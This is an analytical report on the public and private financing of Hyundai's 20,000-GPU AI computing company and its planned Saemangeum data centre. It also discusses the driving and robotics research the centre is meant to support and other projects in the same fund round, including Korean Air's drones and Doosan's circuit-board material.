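Dividing 2,204.1 billion won by 20,000 GPUs gives about 110 million won each, or $82,000 at Choi's exchange rate. That figure includes the chip and whatever else the company buys with the money, such as servers, networking and storage, and possibly space at the temporary sites.

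As a rough comparison, Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai, Nvidia to Build AI Factory for Mobility Solutions* (2025) reported an earlier plan for 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and an investment of about $3 billion, which would be about $60,000 per GPU. That investment was meant to develop physical AI in South Korea more broadly, so the two figures may not cover the same things. Newer and more expensive chips could also explain the difference.

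To estimate the rent the company needs, we can assume that the equipment lasts five years and is worth nothing afterwards, and that the company pays an average of 3.5% interest on its loans. The average would be 3.5% if the rate were 2.85% on the public loan and 4.35% on the private loans. That public rate would be within the 2 to 3% range that officials originally planned for the fund's low-interest loans. These assumptions are all illustrative, because press reports do not include the actual rates.

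Spreading 110 million won per GPU over five years, or 43,800 hours, gives about 2,520 won per GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. First-year interest on 1,763.3 billion won is 61.7 billion won, which adds 350 won per GPU-hour. If the GPUs run only 60% of the time, each hour of use costs more because the same costs are spread over fewer hours.

| Won per GPU-hour used | Full use | 60% use |
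|---|---:|---:|
| Equipment | 2,520 | 4,190 |
| Interest in the first year | 350 | 590 |
| **Total** | **2,870** | **4,780** |

These figures leave out electricity, staff, repairs, the cost of the building and any profit for shareholders. Electricity could cost about as much as the interest. A GPU that draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, would use 360 won of electricity an hour at 180 won per kilowatt-hour. Interest falls as the company repays its debt. With equal repayments over five years, interest at full use would drop from 350 won an hour to about 70 in the last year.

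The lifetime of the chips matters more than the interest rate. The equipment cost at full use rises from 2,520 to about 3,150 won an hour if the chips are useful for only four years, and falls to about 2,100 if they last six.

### What the cheap loan is worth

In this example, the public fund charges 1.5 percentage points less than the private lenders. On 1 trillion won, that saves the company 15 billion won in the first year, or about 86 won per GPU-hour at full use, which lowers the cost of computing by 3%. The company would lose the same amount if the chips ran 97% of the time instead of 100%.

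The total saving depends on how quickly the company repays the loan. With five equal annual repayments, it would save 45 billion won, about 2% of the package. If it repaid the whole sum at the end of the fifth year, it would save 75 billion won.

It is hard to say which market interest rate the public loan should be compared with. Hyundai Motor is an established company with large profits, and it can borrow cheaply without help. HMG AI Factory is new, with one main asset and no customers outside the group so far. A lender that looked only at the new company would charge it a higher rate than its parent, Hyundai Motor. The public loan seems generous compared with that higher rate, but much less so compared with Hyundai Motor's.

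The fund's equity investment may be worth as much to Hyundai as its low-interest loan. A private investor would want a high return on a minority stake in a company whose machines quickly lose value. If that investor wanted 12% a year and the fund accepted 5%, the difference on the fund's 216 billion won investment would be 15 billion won a year, the same as the first-year saving on the loan. Public discussion of low-interest lending leaves out this part of the support.

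Lenders elsewhere have also become more willing to finance chips. In August 2026 Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with six finance companies, including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to create financing platforms for its customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called chips an "investable asset", according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Lines Up $500 Billion AI Financing Push* (2026). Khan (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* that analysts took the plan as a sign of how strongly AI infrastructure now attracts capital. However, the memorandums are not loans, and Nvidia has an interest in helping its customers borrow.

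### Who gains from a low rent

Heavy borrowing makes the shareholders' return very sensitive to the rent. If HMG AI Factory earns 5% a year on its 2,204.1 billion won of assets after running costs and depreciation (the yearly loss in the equipment's value), it makes about 110 billion won. After 61.7 billion in interest, shareholders have 48.5 billion before tax, a return of 11%. If the company earns 3%, they have 4.4 billion, a return of 1%.

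The Hyundai affiliates can do well in either case because they are also the company's customers. If they agreed to cut the yearly rent by 10 billion won, they would save 10 billion as customers. The company's profit would fall by the same amount, so they would lose 5.1 billion as shareholders and the public fund would lose the other 4.9 billion. The group's net gain of 4.9 billion won would come entirely from the fund.

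The affiliates have different interests in the rent, however. Hyundai Motor and Kia will be big customers and gain from low rent. AutoEver owns more of the computing company than any other affiliate, and its outside shareholders would prefer high rent. AutoEver may also earn fees for running the machines, since Hyundai intends to use AutoEver's experience in managing computing resources. Those fees would come out of the rent before lenders or shareholders received anything.

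Tax law discourages affiliates from charging each other prices far from market rates. Fair-trade law requires large business groups to disclose big internal transactions, so some of the lease terms may become public once the affiliates sign them. The fund could protect itself by insisting on a minimum rent or on a fixed dividend paid before the affiliates receive theirs, but press reports do not mention any such condition.

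They also don't explain how the fund will sell its stake. HMG AI Factory isn't listed on a stock exchange, and few outsiders would want a minority holding in a company that works for Hyundai. Hyundai is the most natural buyer, which would put the fund in a weak bargaining position unless it agreed on a price in advance. One common solution is a put option, a right to sell the shares back at a set price. An option that guaranteed the fund its money back plus a modest return would make its stake much more like a loan, provided the affiliates could afford to honour it.

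The shareholders' 440.8 billion won, almost half of it public money, protects private lenders from losses. The fund's shares therefore make the private loans safer, even though the private lenders give the fund nothing in return.

### Why Hyundai would use a separate company

A jointly owned company lets each affiliate contribute some capital and pay for the computing it uses. If Hyundai Motor had instead bought all the chips and let other affiliates use them, its shareholders would have carried the whole risk, and it would have had to charge Kia, AutoEver and the others for their share.

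Sharing can reduce the number of GPUs the group needs. Suppose one affiliate needs 12,000 GPUs from January to June and 4,000 from July to December, and another needs the reverse. If each bought enough for its busiest months, they would own 24,000 and use two thirds of them on average. Together they need only 16,000, all in use year-round. Real demand will not balance this neatly, and all the affiliates may need more capacity at the same time, for example before a new car model comes out. Even so, the figures for 60% use show how much the group could save if pooling kept the GPUs busier.

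The structure may also keep debt out of the affiliates' accounts. Listed South Korean companies follow international accounting standards, which require a company that controls another to include all of the other company's debts in its consolidated accounts. No single affiliate will own more than half of HMG AI Factory. If auditors decide that none of them controls it, the 1,763.3 billion won of loans will not appear as debt in any affiliate's accounts. Auditors also look at contracts and voting arrangements, so they could still decide that an affiliate controls the company without owning a majority of it.

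The form of the rent can also affect Kia's balance sheet. If Kia leases particular machines for several years at a fixed rent, it must record the future payments as a liability, but if it buys computing time from a shared pool, it generally records the cost as it uses the service. The press has described the business both as leasing and as a cloud service.

Hyundai probably did not set up a separate company mainly to keep debt off its balance sheet. Hyundai Motor has committed 2.89 trillion won to the Seoul research complex alone, more than the whole HMG AI Factory package, so the group could have carried the chips on its own books.

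A stronger reason is to limit the affiliates' losses. They risk the 224.8 billion won they have promised for shares, plus whatever the leases oblige them to pay. Lenders might ask Hyundai Motor to guarantee the loans, but South Korea's fair-trade law bars companies in the largest business groups from guaranteeing the debts of domestic affiliates, with a few exceptions. Lenders to such projects often ask for other commitments, such as a promise to put in more capital if the project runs short. Press reports do not mention any guarantee or similar promise in this deal.

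Hyundai is also putting the chips and the building in separate companies. 송 reported that the group wanted specialists to handle construction and computing separately, and to speed up the work. The split also makes financial sense because a data-centre building can last for decades, so its lenders can wait longer for repayment than lenders to the chip company can. The November package pays for chips, and the building company will need its own finance. HMG AI Factory will presumably pay that company for space once the centre opens, adding to the costs it must cover from the rent it collects.

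### How ageing chips affect lenders and shareholders

When a better GPU comes out, customers will pay less to use the old one and buyers will pay less for it, even though it usually still works, because the new chip does more calculations for the same electricity. Faisal noted that new generations of AI chips now come out about once a year, which makes it risky to buy them with borrowed money.

Lenders risk the equipment losing value faster than the borrower repays the loan. Suppose the company buys all the equipment at once and its resale value falls by 35% a year. The table compares that value with the remaining debt if the company repays in equal annual amounts over five or ten years. Amounts are in billions of won.

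| End of year | Resale value | Debt on five-year loans | Debt on ten-year loans |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,433 | 1,411 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 931 | 1,058 | 1,411 |
| 3 | 605 | 705 | 1,234 |
| 4 | 393 | 353 | 1,058 |
| 5 | 256 | 0 | 882 |

If the company closed at the end of the third year, lenders with five-year loans would recover 605 billion of the 705 billion won they were owed. Lenders with ten-year loans would lose 629 billion won, more than half of what they were owed. In this example, the 20% paid by shareholders would fully protect lenders for no more than two years, even with fast repayment. If the value fell more slowly, by 20% of the original price each year, five-year loans would stay fully covered.

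The public fund would lose money as both shareholder and lender. It supplies 57% of the loans, so it would bear 57% of any shortfall on them if all lenders ranked equally. In the ten-year case, that is about 357 billion won of the 629 billion won shortfall. Its 216 billion won of shares would also be worthless, bringing its total loss to about 573 billion won, before counting any interest or dividends already received. Private lenders would lose 272 billion won, and Hyundai affiliates would lose 225 billion won on their shares. If private lenders had to be repaid before the fund, the fund would bear more of the loss. Press reports do not include the loans' ranking, maturity or collateral.

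Shareholders have more to gain than lenders if the chips age slowly, because lenders want the chips to keep their value until the last repayment, while shareholders may make most of their profit after it. Suppose the company repays its loans after five years, and each old GPU can still earn 1,000 won an hour above running costs for 60% of the time. The GPUs would then bring in about 105 billion won a year. The public fund would be entitled to about 51 billion won of that through its 49% stake, and the lenders would receive nothing.

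Long take-or-pay leases would shift this risk to Hyundai Motor and Kia. If the two carmakers had to pay a fixed rent for five years, the company could repay its lenders even if the resale value of the chips collapsed. The carmakers would then be paying more for old chips than newer ones would cost them elsewhere. For lenders, such a contract with a profitable carmaker is better security than the chips themselves.

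## The Saemangeum data centre and what Hyundai will use it for

HMG AI Factory has approval for the funding to buy its chips, but the data centre meant to house them has not been built. Hyundai plans to start construction at Saemangeum in March 2027 and open the centre in early 2030. It is the largest part of a plan worth about 9 trillion won, which also includes solar farms, a hydrogen plant, a robot factory and a "hydrogen city". Hyundai wants the computing power mainly to train AI models that drive cars and control robots.

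### How the plan developed

The plan started as an agreement about chips that did not name a site. On 31 October 2025, Hyundai Motor Group (2025) announced that it and Nvidia aimed to use 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs to train, test and deploy AI models for cars, factories and robots. The announcement did not include an order for any chips. On the same day, the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's science ministry. They expected about $3 billion of investment in physical AI, covering two technology centres as well as data centres.

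Hyundai named the site four months later, on 27 February 2026, when it signed a memorandum with the government and North Jeolla Province to invest about 9 trillion won at Saemangeum. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) described a data centre that would grow in phases to 50,000 GPUs, which left the company free to start with far fewer. The land ministry said simply that the centre would deploy 50,000 GPUs, Jin and Kim reported that day in *Hyundai Motor Group to invest $6.3 bln in AI data centre*.

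The state has been reclaiming Saemangeum from the sea for more than 20 years, at first partly for farmland and later to bring industry to a long-disadvantaged region. Slow progress has made people cynical. When Kim Min-seok, the leader of the ruling Democratic Party, visited in October 2026, he acknowledged that people had called the plans "hope torture", but said the plans now looked much clearer, 김 reported.

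Hyundai said it chose Saemangeum for its renewable energy and its rail, port and airport links, but much of that transport does not exist yet. A revised master plan for the area, which 김 described in November, schedules two berths at a new port for 2027, the airport for 2030 and the railway for 2033. A data centre can operate without a railway once its equipment has arrived, but a robot factory due for completion in 2029 would have to rely on roads and the port for its first few years.

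Lenders became involved in the spring. Asia Business Daily's *With Regional, Hydrogen, and Robotics Advantages, Why Hyundai's Saemangeum Is Emerging* reported in April that people in finance doubted Hyundai could pay the full 9 trillion won itself and expected it to seek public money for the data centre first. KDB and other policy lenders then signed an agreement with the group, according to Financial News (2026). The doubt is a little surprising, because 9 trillion won is only about 7% of the 125.2 trillion won Hyundai plans to invest in South Korea from 2026 to 2030. Hyundai probably had enough cash but many other uses for it.

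Nvidia's Jensen Huang visited Seoul in June. After Hyundai's chairman, Euisun Chung, invited him to invest at Saemangeum, Huang came up with the name "Saemangeum AI Valley" and said he was keen to take part, according to 홍 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "韓, AI인프라 확장 필수"…AI팩토리 구축 협력[젠슨황 방한 4대 키워드①]*. Hyundai has since adopted the name but has not announced any investment by Nvidia in the site.

At a strategy briefing on 12 August, Jin Eun-sook, Hyundai's technology head, said the group would build its own AI models for products such as cars and robots, and buy AI from outside for office work. She also said the group had chosen a 500-megawatt site for the data centre.

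On 30 October Hyundai announced that it would set up the project's two SPCs in November, one for the building and one, HMG AI Factory, for the chips. *현대차그룹, 새만금 9조 투자 시동···AI 데이터센터부터 짓는다* (황, 2026) describes the planned building as a "hyperscale", or very large, data centre. AutoEver is to help build and run the computing systems inside it, according to *현대오토에버, 새만금 AI 사업에 1146억원…GPU 서비스 진출* (이, 2026).

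Because of the split, a delay by one company can cause problems for the other. If the building is late, HMG AI Factory must keep its chips elsewhere while paying interest on them. The building company collects no rent on an expensive, empty hall if the chips are late.

### What the 9 trillion won covers

The five parts of the plan add up to 8.9 trillion won, which Hyundai rounds to 9 trillion. The dates in the table come from Hyundai's February plan and later announcements, including those in *현대차그룹, 새만금사무소 개소…9조 대형 프로젝트 본궤도* (임, 2026).

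| Part | Trillion won | Share | Construction starts | Target for completion |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| AI data centre | 5.8 | 65.2% | March 2027 | Service from early 2030 |
| Solar power | 1.3 | 14.6% | Late 2027 | 2029, with more capacity by 2035 |
| Hydrogen plant | 1.0 | 11.2% | Late 2027 | 2029, then expansion |
| Robot factory and parts cluster | 0.4 | 4.5% | 2028 | 2029 |
| AI hydrogen city | 0.4 | 4.5% | Not stated | Not stated |
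| **Total** | **8.9** | **100%** | | |

The hydrogen plant would use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and supply fuel for buses, trams and other vehicles. The robot factory would make about 30,000 robots a year, including wearable ones. It would also work as a foundry, building robots to other companies' designs. The plan for the hydrogen city is the vaguest. Hyundai describes it as a place where homes and transport would run on locally made hydrogen and use AI systems. The province still wants to change the law to give the city a legal basis and make it eligible for state money.

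Hyundai expects the whole plan to generate 16 trillion won of economic activity and about 71,000 jobs in South Korea. The job figure includes work at suppliers and in shops where employees spend their wages, so far fewer people would work at Saemangeum itself. The figure may also be too high, because almost two thirds of the money goes to the data centre. Data centres need few staff once they open, and a large part of the money for this one would pay for imported chips.

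Hyundai said it would complete most of these facilities in 2029, while the province says the group will spend the money by 2035. Both dates can be right if the first phase opens around 2029 and later phases add solar panels, hydrogen equipment and GPUs.

### Where the power will come from

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and a 500 MW site is normally one that could draw up to 500 MW at once. At 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, the 20,000 GPUs in the November package would need 40 MW, and all 50,000 would need 100 MW. Newer chips tend to use more power, but even at 4 kilowatts each, 50,000 GPUs would use less than half the site's capacity, so Jin's 500 MW is best understood as room for growth.

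In September Hyundai set up a company to build 200 MW of solar power. Solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sunlight, and in South Korea they average about 15% of it over a year. The 200 MW would therefore average about 30 MW, against a 40 MW load. The table compares what the site could use with what solar farms could supply.

| | Rated size (MW) | Average over a year (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|
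| **Use** | | |
| 20,000 GPUs | 40 | 40 |
| 50,000 GPUs | 100 | 100 |
| Data-centre site at full capacity | 500 | 500 |
| **Supply** | | |
| First solar company | 200 | 30 |
| Hyundai's solar target for 2035 | about 1,000 | 150 |
| Hyundai's wider renewable project, if all solar | 1,800 | 270 |

Over a year, the first solar company would produce about three quarters of the electricity that 20,000 GPUs would use, or less than a third of what 50,000 would use. Hyundai Motor Group wrote in February that solar would provide "reliable, predictable baseload power", but baseload power must be available all the time, and solar panels produce nothing at night. Without a great deal of storage, they cannot provide it. The data centre will need the national grid, large batteries or both.

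The hydrogen plant makes the problem harder, because Hyundai plans a capacity of 200 MW, which at full output would use as much electricity as 100,000 GPUs. But the plant can run at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and stop at night, while a data centre has to run almost all the time to pay for its chips. If Hyundai gives the GPUs priority and makes hydrogen with the leftover power, the two facilities could share solar farms fairly well, although the expensive hydrogen plant would then be idle for much of the day.

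Land is another limit. A solar farm needs roughly 10,000 square metres per megawatt, so 200 MW would take up about 2 million square metres, but Hyundai's whole site measures 1.124 million. Most of the panels will therefore have to go elsewhere at Saemangeum, on other reclaimed land or on water, and will need power lines to connect them.

Officials were still working out the electricity supply this autumn. On 8 September the province, Hyundai, the national electricity company KEPCO and seven other bodies started a task force to match Hyundai's demand with local renewable power, according to 김 (2026), in *전북도, 새만금 RE100 산업거점 조성 속도낸다*. The task force was to meet monthly to discuss power sources, the grid and how to pay for them. Its members hope the government will designate Saemangeum as an industrial zone for RE100, an international campaign for companies that commit to using only renewable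 electricity.

RE100 companies generally compare their renewable electricity with their total use over a year, so Hyundai could sell surplus solar power at noon, buy grid power at midnight and still meet the target on paper. That would help with its climate commitments but would not reduce the size of the grid connection it needs.

At the end of October the province still listed electricity and water among the problems it had to solve. The revised master plan in November included measures to secure both, and raised the goal for renewable capacity in the whole area from 7,000 to 10,000 MW by around 2035, several years after the first GPUs are due to start running there. The large grid connection Hyundai needs by 2029 looks like the most likely cause of delay at Saemangeum, partly because the group cannot build it alone.

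### Does the budget cover 50,000 GPUs?

At the November package's price of about 110 million won per GPU, 50,000 GPUs would cost 5.5 trillion won, or 95% of the 5.8 trillion won Hyundai has allocated to the data centre. That would leave about 0.3 trillion won for the building, cooling and electrical equipment.

That is very unlikely to be enough. A common rule of thumb is that a data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt, excluding computers. The 100 MW that 50,000 GPUs need would therefore cost about 1.3 trillion won, bringing the total to 6.9 trillion, 1.1 trillion over budget. At these prices, 5.8 trillion won would cover the chips and building space for around 42,000 GPUs. A full 500 MW building would cost about 6.7 trillion won without chips, which is more than the entire budget.

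This is a rough calculation, and there are several ways the numbers could fit after all:

- **Cheaper chips in the original plan.** At the 2025 plan's implied price of about $60,000 each, 50,000 GPUs would cost 4 trillion won at the current exchange rate. That would leave 1.8 trillion won, enough for a 100 MW building. Hyundai may have set its budget with something like that price in mind.
- **Other costs in the November package.** If part of the 2.2 trillion won pays for things other than GPUs, later batches could cost less per GPU.
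- **Money from outside the budget.** Hyundai could pay for later chips from the rent it collects on the first ones, or from a second investment plan. Provincial officials already talk about a second phase.

Another possibility is that the 5.8 trillion won was not meant to cover all 50,000 GPUs. At least some of the chips are included in the total, though, since the land ministry described them as part of the data centre that the money would build, and the province called the November purchase the first project of the 9 trillion won plan.

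The exchange rate has helped Hyundai a little. The dollar fell from about 1,440 won in February, based on Jin and Kim's conversion of 9 trillion won to $6.26 billion, to 1,340 won in late November. Nvidia generally prices its chips in dollars, so 50,000 GPUs at the November price would have cost 5.9 trillion won at February's exchange rate. The won could weaken again before Hyundai orders the rest of the GPUs.

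Hyundai has not published a date for reaching 50,000 GPUs, and the more recent goals are smaller. At an event on 21 October 2026, the group said it aimed to provide services with more than 10,000 GPUs at Saemangeum in the second half of 2029 (김, 2026, *현대차 직원 70%가 AI 쓴다…2029년 GPU 1만장 구축*). Five weeks later, the fund approved money for about 20,000. These figures fit a plan that grows in phases, with 50,000 GPUs probably a goal for the 2030s.

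### When the building and the chips will arrive

Hyundai has kept to its schedule so far, though most of the work has been planning. The data centre's design passed an architectural review on 16 October. Hyundai and the city of Gunsan expect a building permit by the end of the year, followed by detailed design. Construction is due to begin in March 2027. Hyundai also opened an office in Gunsan on 30 October to deal with permits and local officials.

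Hyundai has given slightly different dates for the centre. In February it aimed to complete construction by 2029. On 21 October it spoke of running GPUs there in the second half of 2029, and on 30 October it said formal service would start in early 2030. The dates are consistent if the centre is finished in 2029 and has a trial period before opening to all users a few months later, but the project may also have been delayed by a few months. Chang Jae-hoon, the group's vice chair, told visiting politicians in October that speed mattered most.

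Just under three years is a reasonable time to build a data centre. Saemangeum's unfinished surroundings are a bigger risk than the building. During the same October visit, a state corporation was still presenting its plans for preparing Hyundai's land. The area's wider development also depends on a public developer selling enough bonds at the right time to pay for reclamation, as 김 noted.

Hyundai has not announced when it will order the chips, which model it will buy or where they will run before 2030. Faisal, writing on 1 December, also found no order date or temporary location in reports of the approval. The only firm guide to timing is the October statement that Hyundai would build up its GPU services in stages from the last quarter of 2026.

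AutoEver's plan to use other sites until Saemangeum opens fits that statement. The company could put the chips in the group's existing data centres or rent space from another company. SK, another large business group, faces the same problem. It wants to have an AI data centre with Nvidia running in 2027, and an industry source told 홍 that expanding or renting an existing building was more realistic than finishing a new one in time.

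What the November money will pay for depends on when Hyundai buys the GPUs. If it buys all 20,000 in early 2027 and uses them for five years, they would spend three years elsewhere and only two at Saemangeum. If it waits until late 2029, it would get newer chips than anyone can buy today and could use them at Saemangeum for their whole working lives, but researchers would have to manage without them for three years.

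Hyundai seems most likely to install some GPUs at temporary sites from 2027 and have the rest delivered when the building is ready. It could move the early ones to Saemangeum later, but engineers would have to shut them down, transport heavy racks and connect them to a new cooling system. Hyundai might decide that this is not worth the trouble for chips already two or three years old, so some of the GPUs bought for the project may never go to Saemangeum.

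### Training a model to drive

Self-driving systems used to consist mainly of separate programs. One found cars and pedestrians in the camera images, another predicted where they would go, and a third chose a path. Engineers could check each program on its own, but errors in the first caused errors in the others, and nobody could write rules for every situation on the road.

Hyundai is developing end-to-end models instead. An end-to-end model is one large neural network that takes in data from the car's sensors and directly produces a path or commands for steering and braking. According to 송, the Saemangeum centre will train and test such models 24 hours a day. The usual process has five steps:

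1. Cars record what their sensors detect and what the driver does. Engineers select useful clips, such as a difficult left turn.
2. The model receives the start of a clip and predicts the path the driver took over the next few seconds.
3. The GPUs measure how far the prediction was from the real path and slightly adjust the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. They repeat this over millions of clips.
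4. The model drives in a simulator, where it has to live with the results of its own decisions.
5. Engineers test it on situations it has not seen before. They use its failures to choose new clips and simulations, and then start again.

A model that only copies good drivers learns little about recovering from mistakes. Human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of a lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. If the model drifts by 30 centimetres, it is in an unfamiliar position and may drift further. In the simulator, it can make that mistake thousands of times and learn to correct it.

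Simulation also helps with rare dangers. Hyundai plans to create artificial data for bad weather and sudden obstacles. If a fleet meets a particular hazard once every million kilometres, it needs to drive 10 billion kilometres to collect 10,000 examples. A simulator can generate 10,000 variations overnight, with different speeds, lighting and road surfaces. However, a model can also learn the simulator's errors, for example if simulated rain does not blur a camera image the way real rain does. Hyundai therefore needs data from real driving as well as simulation.

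The goal is "level 4" driving or higher. A level 4 car drives itself within certain limits, such as one city in reasonable weather, and does not need a person ready to take over. Most driver-assistance systems on sale today require the driver to pay attention.

The data centre's GPUs will speed up Hyundai's research on driving models. If one experiment needs 1,000 GPUs for a week, a team with 2,000 can try about 100 ideas in a year, and a team with 20,000 can try about 1,000. The data centre will not steer the cars, because a car has to react in a fraction of a second and cannot rely on a mobile connection. Engineers instead shrink the finished model to fit a computer inside the car.

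Hyundai's technology division has collected about 140 petabytes, or 140 million gigabytes, of sensor data from around 12 million connected cars. This is only about 12 gigabytes per car, equal to a few hours of good video from a single camera, which limits its usefulness for driving models. Most of it is probably simpler information such as speed, braking and battery condition. Those records can help engineers find unusual events, but an end-to-end model also needs images of the road.

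The amount of data also affects the centre's design. Copying 140 petabytes to Saemangeum over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 130 days. Hyundai plans to put large amounts of storage at the site, and has been talking with global technology companies about links to large cloud systems. Once the data is there, the distance from Seoul hardly matters for training, because a delay of a few milliseconds makes little difference to a job that runs for days.

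### Training robots in simulated places

Nobody has millions of hours of recordings of robots doing useful work, so simulation is even more important for robots than for cars. Hyundai plans to train robots in digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of real places such as a car factory. A digital twin includes the physics as well as the shape of the building and machines, so a virtual box has weight and a virtual floor has friction.

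A virtual robot then tries a task, such as lifting a part from a shelf, and the software gives it a score. At first the robot mostly fails. The GPUs adjust its model so that movements with high scores become more likely, and the robot tries again. This method, called reinforcement learning, suits a data centre because thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. If 4,000 of them train for one day, they gain almost 11 years of combined experience without breaking equipment or hurting anyone.

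Movements learned in simulation can fail on a real robot because a real part may be slightly heavier or more slippery than its virtual copy. Engineers usually prepare for this by randomly varying the weight, friction and lighting during training, so that the robot learns movements that work under many conditions. They then test those movements on real machines and correct the simulation where it was wrong.

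송 described three kinds of robot work for Saemangeum. The first is models that combine vision and language, so that a robot can look at a workbench, understand a spoken instruction and work out the steps. The second is mobile and service robots for places less orderly than a factory, and the third is precise joint control. Joint control mostly needs many fast simulations, while the vision-language models are closer to large chatbots and need GPUs with a lot of memory.

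In its 2025 announcement, Hyundai listed factory planning as another use for digital twins. Before installing a new production line, engineers can test it on a computer, check that robots will not collide with each other and see whether a task would strain a worker's back. Hyundai also plans a Robot Application Center in South Korea, where staff will check and train robots before delivering them to customers. The centre could send data on real-world failures to Saemangeum for use in simulations, and receive better models in return.

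### Designing vehicles

Hyundai also wants to use the centre for early design sketches, virtual crash tests, aerodynamics and battery cooling. Engineers already simulate the last three. To estimate a car's air resistance, for example, conventional software divides the surrounding air into millions of small cells and calculates how air moves through each one, which can take many hours for a single shape.

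An AI model trained on thousands of finished simulations can estimate the result for a new shape in seconds. The estimate is less accurate than a full simulation, so engineers would use it to compare perhaps 1,000 shapes and then run full simulations of the best ten. If each full simulation takes ten hours, this saves 9,900 hours of computing compared with simulating all 1,000. The model is least reliable for shapes very different from those it was trained on, so it is more useful for refining a familiar saloon than for assessing a radical design.

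Hyundai expects this to reduce repetitive work for researchers and improve quality. It probably needs far fewer GPUs than driving or robotics, and its timing is more flexible, because a design study can often wait until the weekend. It could run when the driving and robotics teams need fewer GPUs.

### Where Hyundai's driving and robotics work stands

The group's Advanced Vehicle Platform division, under Park Min-woo, and its software company 42dot lead the work on driving, as 설 reported in August. They are developing an end-to-end system and what Hyundai calls a large driving model, named by analogy with the large language models behind chatbots.

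At the same time, Hyundai is buying driving technology from Nvidia. *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership*, a March 2026 release from the two carmakers, described cooperation ranging from driver assistance in selected production cars to driverless taxis with Motional, a US company that Hyundai controls. According to the release, the companies still had to settle the details in a separate agreement.

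These two efforts may compete. If Nvidia's system works well, Hyundai could put it in most of its cars and would have less need to train a full model of its own. But rival carmakers can also buy from Nvidia, so Hyundai would gain no lead over them. It would also depend on one supplier for the most valuable software in the car. Jin's August strategy favours building the main product models in-house.

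Hyundai will depend on Nvidia at almost every stage. The 2025 agreement covers Nvidia's chips for training, its Omniverse and Cosmos software for simulating factories and roads, and its Thor computer for running models inside the car. Hyundai can own the data and the finished model, but changing suppliers would mean rebuilding much of the underlying system. That gives Nvidia a strong position in negotiating the price of the next 30,000 GPUs.

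Hyundai's main robotics asset is Boston Dynamics, the US company that makes the four-legged robot Spot. Boston Dynamics is working with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind to put AI models into its robots. Google usually trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so that work may never need the Saemangeum centre. The centre would be more useful for training Hyundai's own models, for customising a partner's model with Hyundai's factory data and for the 30,000 robots a year that the group hopes to build next door.

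Hyundai's announcements on driving and robotics mostly name partners and goals, and do not include results such as how far its cars can travel without human help or how often a robot completes a task. The results it presented in October came from more ordinary uses. One AI model now reads vehicle identification numbers at 73 production steps in its factories, replacing separate models at each plant, and helps catch cars that are in the wrong order on the line. More than 70% of the group's employees use its internal chatbot. Both suggest that Hyundai can bring AI into daily use across a very large company, but neither requires anything close to 20,000 GPUs.

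## The other four projects in the round

Four companies share the remaining 2,125 billion won of the round, slightly less than the Hyundai package. Korean Air and Doosan will borrow, HD Hydrogen will sell shares that investors can later exchange or return, and a specially created fund will invest in NX3 Games. Korean Air's drones and Doosan's circuit-board material have documented links to AI, but HD Hydrogen's fuel-cell project and NX3 Games' project do not.

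### Korean Air: drones and air taxis

Korean Air has built and repaired military aircraft since the 1970s and now hopes to sell many more drones. Its 1.1 trillion won in loans will help pay for a research centre in Bucheon, next to Seoul, and a larger drone factory in the southern port of Busan.

The drone business is moving from development into production. According to *창업 81년, 통합 대한항공·방산으로 도약* (최, 2026), the company completed the first production model of a large reconnaissance drone in April 2026 and will start delivering the drone to the air force in 2027. It also leads work on a "wingman", an unmanned stealth aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter.

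Korean Air was already building a factory in Busan when the committee voted, and aims to finish it in 2029. The factory will have about 53,000 square metres of floor space. Staff there will also make airliner parts and upgrade military aircraft, so some of the loan may support the company's older businesses.

The Bucheon centre is more speculative. It will work on urban air mobility, which mostly means small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few passengers across a city. 황 (2026), in *대한항공, R&D 투자 32%↑···비행기 넘어 '에어택시'*, put its cost at 1.2 trillion won. Korean Air spent 39.1 billion won on research and development in the first half of 2026, so the centre will cost about as much as 15 years of research at that rate. The loan would not fully cover this site alone, and the airline will have to find the rest of the money for both sites.

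Korean Air can repay its loan with income from its whole business, which brought in about 16.5 trillion won last year, whereas HMG AI Factory will depend on rent from its chips. Korean Air has to repay even if nobody buys an air taxi. The lenders' main risks are therefore the usual ones for an airline, such as expensive fuel or another pandemic, and the merger with Asiana Airlines on 17 December 2026, which will combine two workforces and booking systems. KDB, which manages the public fund, started that merger in 2020 when it decided to sell Asiana to Korean Air, so it knows this borrower well.

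The loan can be safe for the lenders and still fail as industrial policy. The government wants a new export industry, but the lenders will earn the same interest whether Korean Air exports hundreds of drones or none. 최 concluded that the company still has to mass-produce the aircraft it is developing and sell them abroad. At home its main customer is the military, whose orders depend on the defence budget. Air taxis need safety certification before they can carry paying passengers, and nobody yet knows how many people will pay to use them.

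In July FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon said that none of the fund's 21 approved projects involved a Busan company, 임 reported. Korean Air has its headquarters in Seoul, but the Busan factory will bring some of the money to Busan. Spending in Bucheon doesn't count toward the fund's 40% regional target because the city is in the Seoul metropolitan area.

At the same July meeting, Korean Air said it would develop physical AI for aviation and an "intelligent" operating system for managing a battlefield. On 3 September it held a conference on AI for unmanned aircraft (김, 2026, *대한항공, 무인기 기술교류회 개최…"피지컬 AI로 미래 전장 대응*). Two weeks later it announced that it had flown its own AI-based drones as a swarm and simulated a joint attack (서, 2026, *대한항공, 독자 개발 ‘AI 드론’ 군집비행·군집타격 시연 성료*). AI is well suited to swarms because the drones have to keep their distance from each other and divide up tasks without a pilot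 for each one. The plans and tests are clearly linked to AI, but most of the loan will probably pay for buildings and equipment, and press reports do not give the amount that will go to AI.

### Doosan: the material under the chips

Doosan makes copper-clad laminate (CCL), the sheet material that other companies use to make circuit boards. It is an insulating layer, usually resin-soaked glass cloth, with thin copper foil bonded to it. Board makers etch away most of the copper, leaving narrow tracks that carry signals between chips. For complicated boards, they press many of these layers together.

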